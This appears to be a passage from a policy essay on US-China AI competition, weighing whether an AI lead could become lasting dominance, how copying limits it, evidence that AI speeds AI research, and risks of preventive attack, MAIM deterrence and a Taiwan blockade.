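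The entente would be a distinct end-state only if its members shared decision-making power as well as AI products. A coalition with its own rules and votes might outlast the American lead, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did. The agency has kept working for almost seventy years, long after other countries acquired the nuclear technology that the United States once had nearly to itself. Without such rules and votes, the coalition would last only as long as its members needed American AI more than they feared depending on it.

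Shared power could also ease the commitment problem in a bargain with China. Washington would find it harder to break its word if it needed the consent of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to tighten the controls again, and if those countries had signed the agreement too. But China would still have to believe that they would refuse an American request, and the Dutch and the Japanese have given in to American pressure over chipmaking equipment before.

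## Could a lead in AI become lasting dominance?

A lead in AI would bring lasting dominance only if the United States could turn better models into military power, wealth or control of essential supplies before China caught up. AI has begun to speed up AI research, but there is much less evidence that better models make a country stronger. A lead of 12 to 24 months, Anthropic's target for 2028, would probably be too short for the United States to gain these advantages.

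### A unipolar world and a race to win

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had not. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. He was certain that American companies would have those chips. He thought the world would be bipolar if China got them too, and otherwise unipolar, at least for a while, because only the United States and its allies would have such models.

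Amodei wrote that it was "unclear whether the unipolar world will last," but that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help make smarter AI. In a footnote, he added that he wanted to deny authoritarian governments military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI. As of late 2026, Chinese models are only months behind US ones, so the unipolar world has not arrived.

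He also thought that parity would favour China, which has a large industrial base and could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. This is awkward for the other half of his argument, because if those advantages would decide a contest between countries with equal models, they could also make up for somewhat worse models.

The Trump administration expressed less doubt six months later. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, and the president's foreword calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. The plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. It compares winning this race to winning the space race. The space race is a precedent for something less than dominance, since the Soviet Union remained a military rival for two decades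 after Americans landed on the Moon.

A country could sell most of the world's AI and still be unable to coerce China. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a much stronger position, a decisive strategic advantage, as enough technological and other superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Amodei's unipolar world lies somewhere between the two. It requires a gap in power that rivals can't close, but not conquest.

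### From better models to a stronger army

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition of about the same size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the lopsided result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

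He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, and a six-month lead equals five. Without the speed-up, a two-year lead seldom decides a war.

An army also has to test new weapons, buy them in quantity and learn to use them. Suppose the United States is two years ahead in AI and designs a new drone two years before China. If the Pentagon takes four years to get the drone to its troops and the Chinese army takes two, both armies receive it at the same time. AI could shorten these delays, but the lead in weapons would still depend on which country shortened them more.

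Unlike Iraq, China has hundreds of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would overcome even that arsenal. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles in their launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He points to the 99% interception rate when Iran fired about 300 missiles at Israel. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would still get through. An American president would have to trust a defense that nobody could fully test, and could lose several cities if it fell slightly short.

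The Gulf War is also a poor example of lasting control. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

A lead in AI models should produce results soonest in cyberattacks, because they need no factories. Aschenbrenner thinks that if AI progress became fast enough, a lead of only months could be decisive, because superhuman hacking might shut down a less advanced military. The Mythos model described earlier makes this more plausible than it was when he wrote. But defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, and they repair the ones an attack reveals. A cyber advantage might allow one devastating surprise attack, but it would be hard to base decades of superiority on it.

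### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without threatening anyone, by growing until its economy dwarfed every other country's. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative.

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. If two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays larger by the same ratio. Davidson thinks growth could instead become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and so on. His illustration uses the equation

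*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly size feeds growth. At any moment the growth rate is *k* times the size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If one country starts twice as large as another, it will be 11 times as large by the time it has grown tenfold, and about 100 times as large by the time it has grown a hundredfold. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of the path. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

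The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If other countries trade with one another, they form a larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already exceed that share, and the United States might reach it alone. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar relative gain would take the United States to about 70%.

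Davidson worries most about the objection that other countries could copy American technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technology that others had spent decades inventing. To prevent such copying, Washington would have to stop American companies from selling many of their best products abroad, which would make the United States poorer in the short run.

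Davidson gives the example of a German factory. American AI could design a new robot and teach German workers to build it with their existing machines. Both sides would profit, and American AI companies would compete fiercely for the business. But the factory, and much of the knowledge of how to run it, would be in Germany. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so he expects most manufacturing to take place abroad even if the United States is well ahead in AI.

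He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a US-led bloc that extends today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Even that might not last, because the leader would stop growing when it reached the physical limits of technology, and the others would catch up. Davidson answers that the leader could first claim most of the solar system's energy and raw materials, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. That could make a temporary lead permanent, but it is far beyond anything export controls could achieve by 2028.

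### Controlling what others need

The United States could also try to hold rivals back by controlling the supply of things they cannot make themselves. The Action Plan says that the United States and its close allies have near-monopolies on many critical parts of chipmaking. It proposes to extend export controls from complete chipmaking machines to the sub-systems inside them.

This route is the only one of the three that already exists, but much of the monopoly belongs to the allies. The plan calls for them to adopt American controls. If they refuse, it suggests tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which Washington claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. An embargo also leaves China with the chips it has already bought, so it slows the growth of Chinese computing power but doesn't reverse it.

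The plan's other aims conflict with this one. It promotes the export packages described earlier, and it encourages open-weight models because they could become global standards. The White House hopes that widespread use will bring lasting influence, and it may. But Chinese laboratories can also download these models, study them and build on them.

### How copying limits the lead

A simple model shows how much depends on copying. Let *G* be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's effective compute and the follower's. Each year, two things change it:

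change in *G* = (leader's growth − follower's growth) − *s* × *G*

The growth rates, also in logarithms, are what each country achieves by its own efforts. The last term is what the follower gains through copying, theft and published research, and *s* is the speed of this catch-up. A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so this term grows with the gap. Eventually copying closes the gap as fast as the leader's faster growth widens it, and *G* settles at the difference in growth rates divided by *s*.

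The table uses the growth rates from the earlier illustration, in which the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's would grow fivefold without copying. The natural logarithms of 10 and 5 differ by about 0.69.

| Speed of catching up (*s*) | Ratio at which the gap settles | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | about 7 |
| 0.25 | 16 | about 14 |
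| 0.1 | about 1,000 | about 36 |
| 0 | never settles | keeps growing |

With steady growth rates, the gap grows without limit only if *s* is zero. In the earlier illustration, which left out copying, a six-month lead grew to 13 months in two years. If *s* is 0.5, the lead grows to only about seven months over the same period.

The model also limits the lead. Even if the follower makes no progress of its own and only copies the leader, the lead settles at 1/*s* years, however fast the leader advances. If *s* is 0.5, that is two years.

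There seems to be no published estimate of *s*. If the growth rates in the table were right, and the lead had already settled at the six to nine months that most professionals estimate, *s* would be between 0.4 and 0.6. For the lead to reach Anthropic's 12 to 24 months, *s* would have to be between 0.15 and 0.3, so the United States and its allies would have to cut copying by a quarter to three quarters, widen the difference in growth, or do some of both.

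DeepSeek's history suggests that companies can quickly copy an idea that outsiders can see. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computation per answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's V3 model was close in performance to American models seven to ten months older, and that turning it into R1 was probably very cheap. He also says AI companies occasionally find a single improvement as useful as a tenfold increase in compute. At the growth rates above, a rival that obtained one such idea through a leak would gain a year of progress.

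Leaks could become rarer once AI does the research. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that no human will then know the important secrets and no human spy will be able to get a job in the laboratory. The commenter also expects the leader to be much harder to hack.

But the same change makes a single theft far more valuable. A spy today can steal an idea or a model. If the model is itself a skilled AI researcher, then as Aschenbrenner points out, the thief can run it on their own chips and start the same process of self-improvement. China would still need enough chips to run many copies, so controls on compute would reduce the damage without eliminating it.

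The value of *s* also depends on the follower. Although both could copy the same technologies, South Korea has closed most of its gap with the United States in output per person, while India is still at about a seventh of the American level. China has excellent engineers and a government determined to catch up, so it is probably among the faster copiers.

### The long delay between invention and power

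The model describes a gap in AI. Whether that becomes a gap in national power depends on how quickly people put AI to use. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Anthropic is wrong about how quickly that will happen. Anthropic's *2028* paper says a government could field a new military AI capability in "weeks, not years".

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding bases his reply on the history of general-purpose technologies, which spread into almost every industry, as electricity did. He studied more than ten of them for his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* and found that they took decades to have their full effect. Electricity changed armies slowly, and more through communications, transport and logistics than through new weapons. On this view, a country gains more from adopting a technology widely than from inventing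 it first.

The delay comes largely from having to reorganise work. Ding describes an experiment in which three engineers at OpenAI built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad code their AI agents had produced. Their main job changed from programming to designing the agents' working environment and checking the results. Ding expects an army or a whole economy to need far longer to adjust than this small team inside an AI company.

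He also disputes Amodei's belief that China would make better use of AI models if both countries' models were equally good. China has large cloud computing companies, such as Alibaba Cloud, but Chinese businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. He thinks the US military probably leads the world in getting private technology firms to help it adopt cloud computing. If he is right, equally good Chinese models are less dangerous for the United States than Amodei fears. The United States might also gain more over 20 years from adopting AI well than from extending its lead by six months.

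The case for export controls also depends on the timescale. If AI transforms national power within two years, it hardly matters that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, because the contest will be over before that industry matures. If the transformation takes more than ten years, China has time to build that industry, and Washington will have used up its advantage before it could affect the outcome.

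Ding's argument depends on AI spreading like earlier technologies, but it may spread faster. Electricity needed new wiring, motors and factory buildings, whereas AI reaches most offices through computers they already own. AI can also help companies adopt it, since an AI agent can rewrite a company's software and train its staff. Ding mentions recursive self-improvement only briefly, which one of his readers called an analytical mistake.

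His joke that transformative AI is always two years away also looks less convincing now. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review, found that most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure in *Situational Awareness* had come true or were on track.

A newer version of the argument accepts that AI will keep improving quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients would still wait because regulation and safety risks make clinical trials take years. They treat such limits as changeable and ask how governments could make trials faster without making them dangerous. By that reasoning, a country that reformed its institutions sooner than its rivals could gain more power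 from the same models.

Some delays exist for good reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. They describe a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. An army at war would accept more risk than a hospital, but a general would still hesitate to rely on a targeting system with that record.

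### How much AI has sped up AI research

AI laboratories have adopted AI far faster than Ding's history would suggest. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the daily work of the company's researchers changed substantially within the year, and that they write code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than coding and experimentation have, because research has many other bottlenecks, and people still choose what to work on and which results to pursue.

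The agents are improving quickly but unevenly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often they finish a task without human help:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. This cost supports Anthropic's claim that research increasingly depends on chips, which would favour the country with more of them.

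The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

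The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, mainly to keep it from competitors. This is sensible for a company that wants to limit copying, but it leaves governments with little evidence for judging the size of a lead.

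In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance explains why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed, noting that OpenAI's had already doubled in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. The usual explanation for OpenAI's jump is a new way of training models to reason. Anthropic's doubling looks similar, so it may come from the same improvement a year later. The frontier is also not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024, which is what we would expect if AI assistance had sped up the whole field again.

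OpenAI's figures on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, raise the same question. They measure how badly each of 13 models predicts unseen text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

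Open-ended research is harder for AI than any of these measures suggest. Kapoor and his co-authors see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on those that need judgement. When leading agents did open-ended AI research for their project and wrote it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers outright.

AI is probably speeding up AI research, though the effect could be small or could more than double the pace. Its effect on dominance depends mainly on whether it speeds up the leader more than the follower. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and AI doubles the leader's rate of growth, from tenfold a year to a hundredfold, while the follower's own efforts still yield only fivefold growth a year. The lead then settles at about 16 months instead of seven. If AI doubles both countries' rates, the lead still settles at seven months.

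METR examined one American company, and there seems to be no comparable public study of a Chinese laboratory. Chinese researchers also have capable agents, since Chinese models are only months behind. They have fewer chips to run those agents on, which is the best reason to expect a smaller speed-up in China, but nobody has shown how much smaller.

The figures are also weak evidence about national power. Software research is close to an ideal case for AI, because the work is digital, much of it is easy to check, and the people doing it built the tools. A shipyard or an air force has none of these advantages. Faster AI research may produce models that can eventually help there, but a doubling of research speed at Anthropic doesn't mean the Pentagon is buying drones faster or the American economy is growing faster.

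### What 12 to 24 months would leave undone

Economic dominance would need more time than this. Davidson estimates that soon after AI can do all human work, the world's stock of machines and factories could double about once a year, although he has since become more open to a faster rate. If the entire American economy doubled every year from then on while the rest of the world stood still, the US share of world output would rise from 25% to 40% after 12 months and to 57% after 24 months. Even on these very generous assumptions, a two-year lead would only just give the United States the more than half of world output that Davidson thinks it needs. It would still have to keep its technology from spreading while it pulled further ahead.

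The United States and its allies together start above that mark, so a coalition would need less time, but it would have to stay together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal wealth, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Japan or the Netherlands might reasonably ask whether it would eventually be left out in the same way. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc of democracies together, but the June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models will not have reassured US allies.

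To achieve military dominance, the United States would have to put new weapons into service faster than China does, or at least not much more slowly. It would also need a way to neutralise China's nuclear weapons that an American president would be willing to rely on. A lead in AI models might help the United States design both, but it would not guarantee either.

Every route also depends on rivals being slow to copy US advances for as long as the dominance is supposed to last. That would take years of tight security in the laboratories, consistent export controls and restraint from companies that would profit by selling abroad. The US record on such measures is poor. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found in May 2026 that the United States had adopted few of the political measures in *Situational Awareness*. The government has also changed direction on chips several times since 2025. For dominance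 to last, the policy would have to survive several presidents, and the rival would have to do nothing drastic in the meantime.

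## Would rivals wait while the lead grew?

China would probably not start a war to stop the United States from pulling ahead in AI, as long as the lead grew slowly and its consequences stayed uncertain. But if Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI was about to leave them defenceless, they might sabotage American data centres or blockade Taiwan while doing so could still make a difference.

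Rivals' reactions to a growing lead are a particular problem for anyone who wants lasting dominance. If the lead grows slowly enough for China to tolerate, China also has time to copy American advances. A sudden, decisive lead would be harder to copy, but it would give China the strongest reason to attack.

### Why a state might attack early

The commitment problem gives a declining state a motive to attack preventively, striking now because its rival will be stronger later. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a government fearing for its country's survival may accept even a risk of nuclear war.

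There are also good reasons to expect restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's project, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to the paper, a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

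In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This is plausible, because once one state had AGI, everyone would know what it could do and that state could use it to help carry out an attack. The United States might therefore be more tempted than China to strike.

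The risk depends heavily on what leaders believe. Writing about a later version of the RAND study in *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) sees a dilemma for government advisers, who may make war more likely if they explain how much powerful AI could change. Advocates of dominance have a worse version of this problem, because when the White House promises dominance, it gives Chinese officials a reason to take the threat seriously years before it exists.

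### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025, proposes using this fear to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals threaten to disable the project. They might begin with cyberattacks and then physically attack data centres if those failed. Each country knows that the others can do this, so none tries to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think great powers would behave roughly like this anyway, and they want governments to make it more predictable.

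The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison shows that sabotage can be a real policy, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

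MAIM works best if AI projects stay visible and vulnerable. Under the proposal, countries would avoid hardening their projects against sabotage, build data centres away from cities and accept some inspection. But a country that wants a durable lead needs tight security, which is the main defence against rivals copying its work and shrinking that lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security in American laboratories could therefore protect the lead from theft but leave China with only more violent ways to interfere.

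### Can rivals see enough, and when should they act?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM requires more intelligence than spies can reliably gather. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he notes that satellite images can reveal a data centre but not a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials although they had been watching Chinese AI for years. A breakthrough might also come too fast for anyone to report it in time, or happen in one of many laboratories that nobody was watching closely. Spies who learn enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy it.

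A false alarm or a missed breakthrough could be disastrous. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. If the United States misses a new kind of Chinese model, China gets superintelligence first. When each government knows the other could easily misjudge it, both have a reason to strike first.

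Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their inspection proposals would reduce the danger. That is a good argument for inspection, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage help. Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes keeping mutual restraint and reassurance but dropping the threats. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would open their laboratories unless forced to.

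Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a strike is unmistakable. Hendrycks and his co-authors name fully automated AI research as a trigger. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, published David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, which argues that such red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Abecassis adds that the automated research could take only days or weeks once it began, leaving too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years.

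They also say that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually. American laboratories handed a growing share of their research to AI during 2026, and no government is publicly known to have treated any step as a reason for sabotage.

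Even a believable threat of attack might not deter a country from seeking dominance. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a country that gives in loses its programme, which is about what it would lose if its rivals attacked, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats would still slow the country down by pushing it towards less alarming methods and making it spend money on protection. In saying this, they concede that MAIM may delay a bid for dominance without preventing it.

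Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the theory into three claims and puts a probability on each, assuming the earlier ones hold:

- China expects the United States to disempower it if only the United States has superintelligence (about 70%).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

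Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 17% chance of the most worrying outcome, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they show that MAIM can be unlikely to work even if each step is more likely than not.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They think anyone who favours the race must accept two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence will give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states understand this and care most about their own survival. If both are true, China has as much reason to fear an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one, and may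 attack before the American project is finished.

They consider three ways in which the United States could avoid this:

1. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race either.
2. The United States might hide its progress. This is unlikely to work, because the project would need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers.
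3. China might wait because it thinks it can win. But that requires a close race, which would leave the United States without the safety margin that a lead was supposed to provide.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma for the United States. If China can steal American work, it can keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Their illustration gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two numbers, which contradicts their explanation.) With these values, holding back is better if there is more than an 11% chance that the rival will too.

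That low threshold depends on how little a country gains from racing alone. The table below changes only that number.

| Value of racing alone | Holding back is better if the chance that the rival does too is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | Never |

Someone who expects the United States to win safely and use its power well may value racing alone at more than 10. Mutual restraint is then no longer the best outcome, and a rival's promise to hold back makes racing more attractive. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they think the winner risks war, loss of control over its AI, and the end of its own democracy. Much of their argument depends on those dangers, which the two starting assumptions don't establish on their own.

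The argument about war also depends on China being able to stop the American project with consequences it would accept. Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might think it could carry out a limited attack without starting a wider war. But American missiles could still reach China after the data centres were destroyed, and Chinese leaders could not be sure that Washington would see the attack as limited.

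James Fearon questions the first assumption, arguing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear powers could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, China can safely wait while the lead grows, but that lead would not give the United States dominance.

### Does a slow lead avoid the trap?

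Katzke and Futerman's argument is about a race to superintelligence. They say a country can pursue a general technological advantage without entering such a race, so ordinary export controls need not provoke a war. The distinction is less clear for people who want the controls because they expect AI to start improving itself.

They doubt that a slow lead could become decisive, because the losing side would see that it was falling behind and intervene early, and because know-how would spread across borders before anyone pulled far enough ahead. The first reason is weaker, since a government can see a trend for years without finding a particular month in which war seems worth it. In what Delaney calls salami-slicing, the United States could enlarge its computing capacity and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step prompted China to act.

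There is some historical support for this. The United States did not attack China as China grew richer and stronger after 1980, and the Soviet Union did not attack the West as it fell behind in the 1980s. In the worked example from the bargaining section, China would rather fight than accept a single jump in American strength from 0.6 to 0.9. It would accept the same rise in four equal steps if the United States conceded enough at each step, though the first concession would have to be nearly the whole prize for that period. If the rise were slower, the United States could concede less.

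Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, thinks the long and unclear period before AGI is riskier than its arrival, because governments may act on wrong guesses about who is ahead. A lead that grew slowly could also seem to become decisive overnight, for example if the United States successfully tested a defence against nuclear missiles. Years of gradual change would not help much if the last part of the shift took a few months.

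A lead that grows slowly therefore avoids most of the trap, mainly because China can defend itself for longer. That suits a government that wants to bargain or gain time. It is much less useful to one that wants dominance, because dominance would eventually require China to lose that ability, and the last years before it did would be the most dangerous.

### What games and models add

The most relevant war game is *Intelligence Rising*, in which players act as governments and AI companies over several rounds of AI development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes lessons from 43 sessions run over four years. Katzke and Futerman cite it because players who were falling behind regularly turned to military conflict. These players felt justified in attacking when no treaty protected their country from whoever got radically transformative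 AI first.

The findings are suggestive, but they are facilitators' observations, not the results of a controlled experiment. The players also knew that the game was about transformative AI and that no one would die if they started a war. The game is better evidence of how people reason once they accept the premise than of whether Chinese leaders will accept it.

The results of mathematical models depend on what the players stand to lose. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race between the United States and China as a series of games. Mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. When Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, cooperation becomes possible. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues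 (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, similarly look for the conditions under which a self-interested country would prefer a moratorium to a race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. It treats AGI as something each country can deploy whenever it chooses, with a large prize for the first to deploy and little for the second. A catastrophe would cause each country a loss of *D*, or 2*D* in total, but each counts only its own loss. Both therefore deploy too early, even though they know about the danger.

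None of these models can show how likely a war is, because nobody knows the true payoffs. But they suggest that shared danger encourages restraint only if governments weigh it heavily enough against the prize. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) conclude from this kind of uncertainty that the United States should put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race, and make itself more resilient whatever course AI takes.

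### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States once had a monopoly on atomic weapons, the kind of monopoly that Burdette and Demelash consider most likely to tempt a leader into war, and some Americans wanted to use it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would let only firm allies have atomic weapons and would destroy any rival's capacity to make them. Over the next few years, other officers and some scientists argued for preventive war.

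The government never adopted the idea. Many officials thought an unprovoked attack was wrong and that the American public would not support it. They also doubted that an attack would work. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. The Harmon report, a military study from May 1949, examined a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

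American intelligence also thought the United States had more time. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. In April 1950 NSC-68, the policy paper that called for a large American military build-up, again rejected preventive war. That September the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, after he publicly advocated preventive war.

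The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, while the United States still had a monopoly on atomic weapons and the Soviets were working on their own bomb. A China that was falling behind in AI might similarly spend heavily to catch up and test American resolve where it had the local advantage, without attacking the United States directly.

The comparison is useful because the leader had a huge advantage, misjudged its rival's progress and still held back. But several differences matter:

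- The Soviet Union had no practical way to stop American bomb production. China could attack American data centres with malware or missiles.
- Atomic bombs did not help scientists to design better bombs. If AI does speed up AI research, waiting costs the weaker side more.
- Preventive war in 1948 meant killing millions of people openly. Today a government could sabotage a data centre secretly, and a president who would refuse to bomb cities might approve that.
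- Both countries now have nuclear weapons, which makes open war far more costly than it was for either side in 1948.

Overall, the history makes a full preventive war look unlikely. It is much weaker evidence against sabotage.

### Taiwan

China might be able to slow American AI without attacking the United States. It claims Taiwan as its territory, and a blockade of the island could stop most advanced AI chips from reaching American companies. If American computing power would otherwise grow 2.5 times a year, a year without any new chips would leave the United States with 40% of the computing power it would have had.

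Export controls strengthen this incentive. The better they work, the less Chinese AI loses if Taiwan's factories stop. China could not easily use the factories itself, since they depend on foreign equipment, spare parts and chemicals. But a country that fears falling behind could still gain by denying the chips to its rival.

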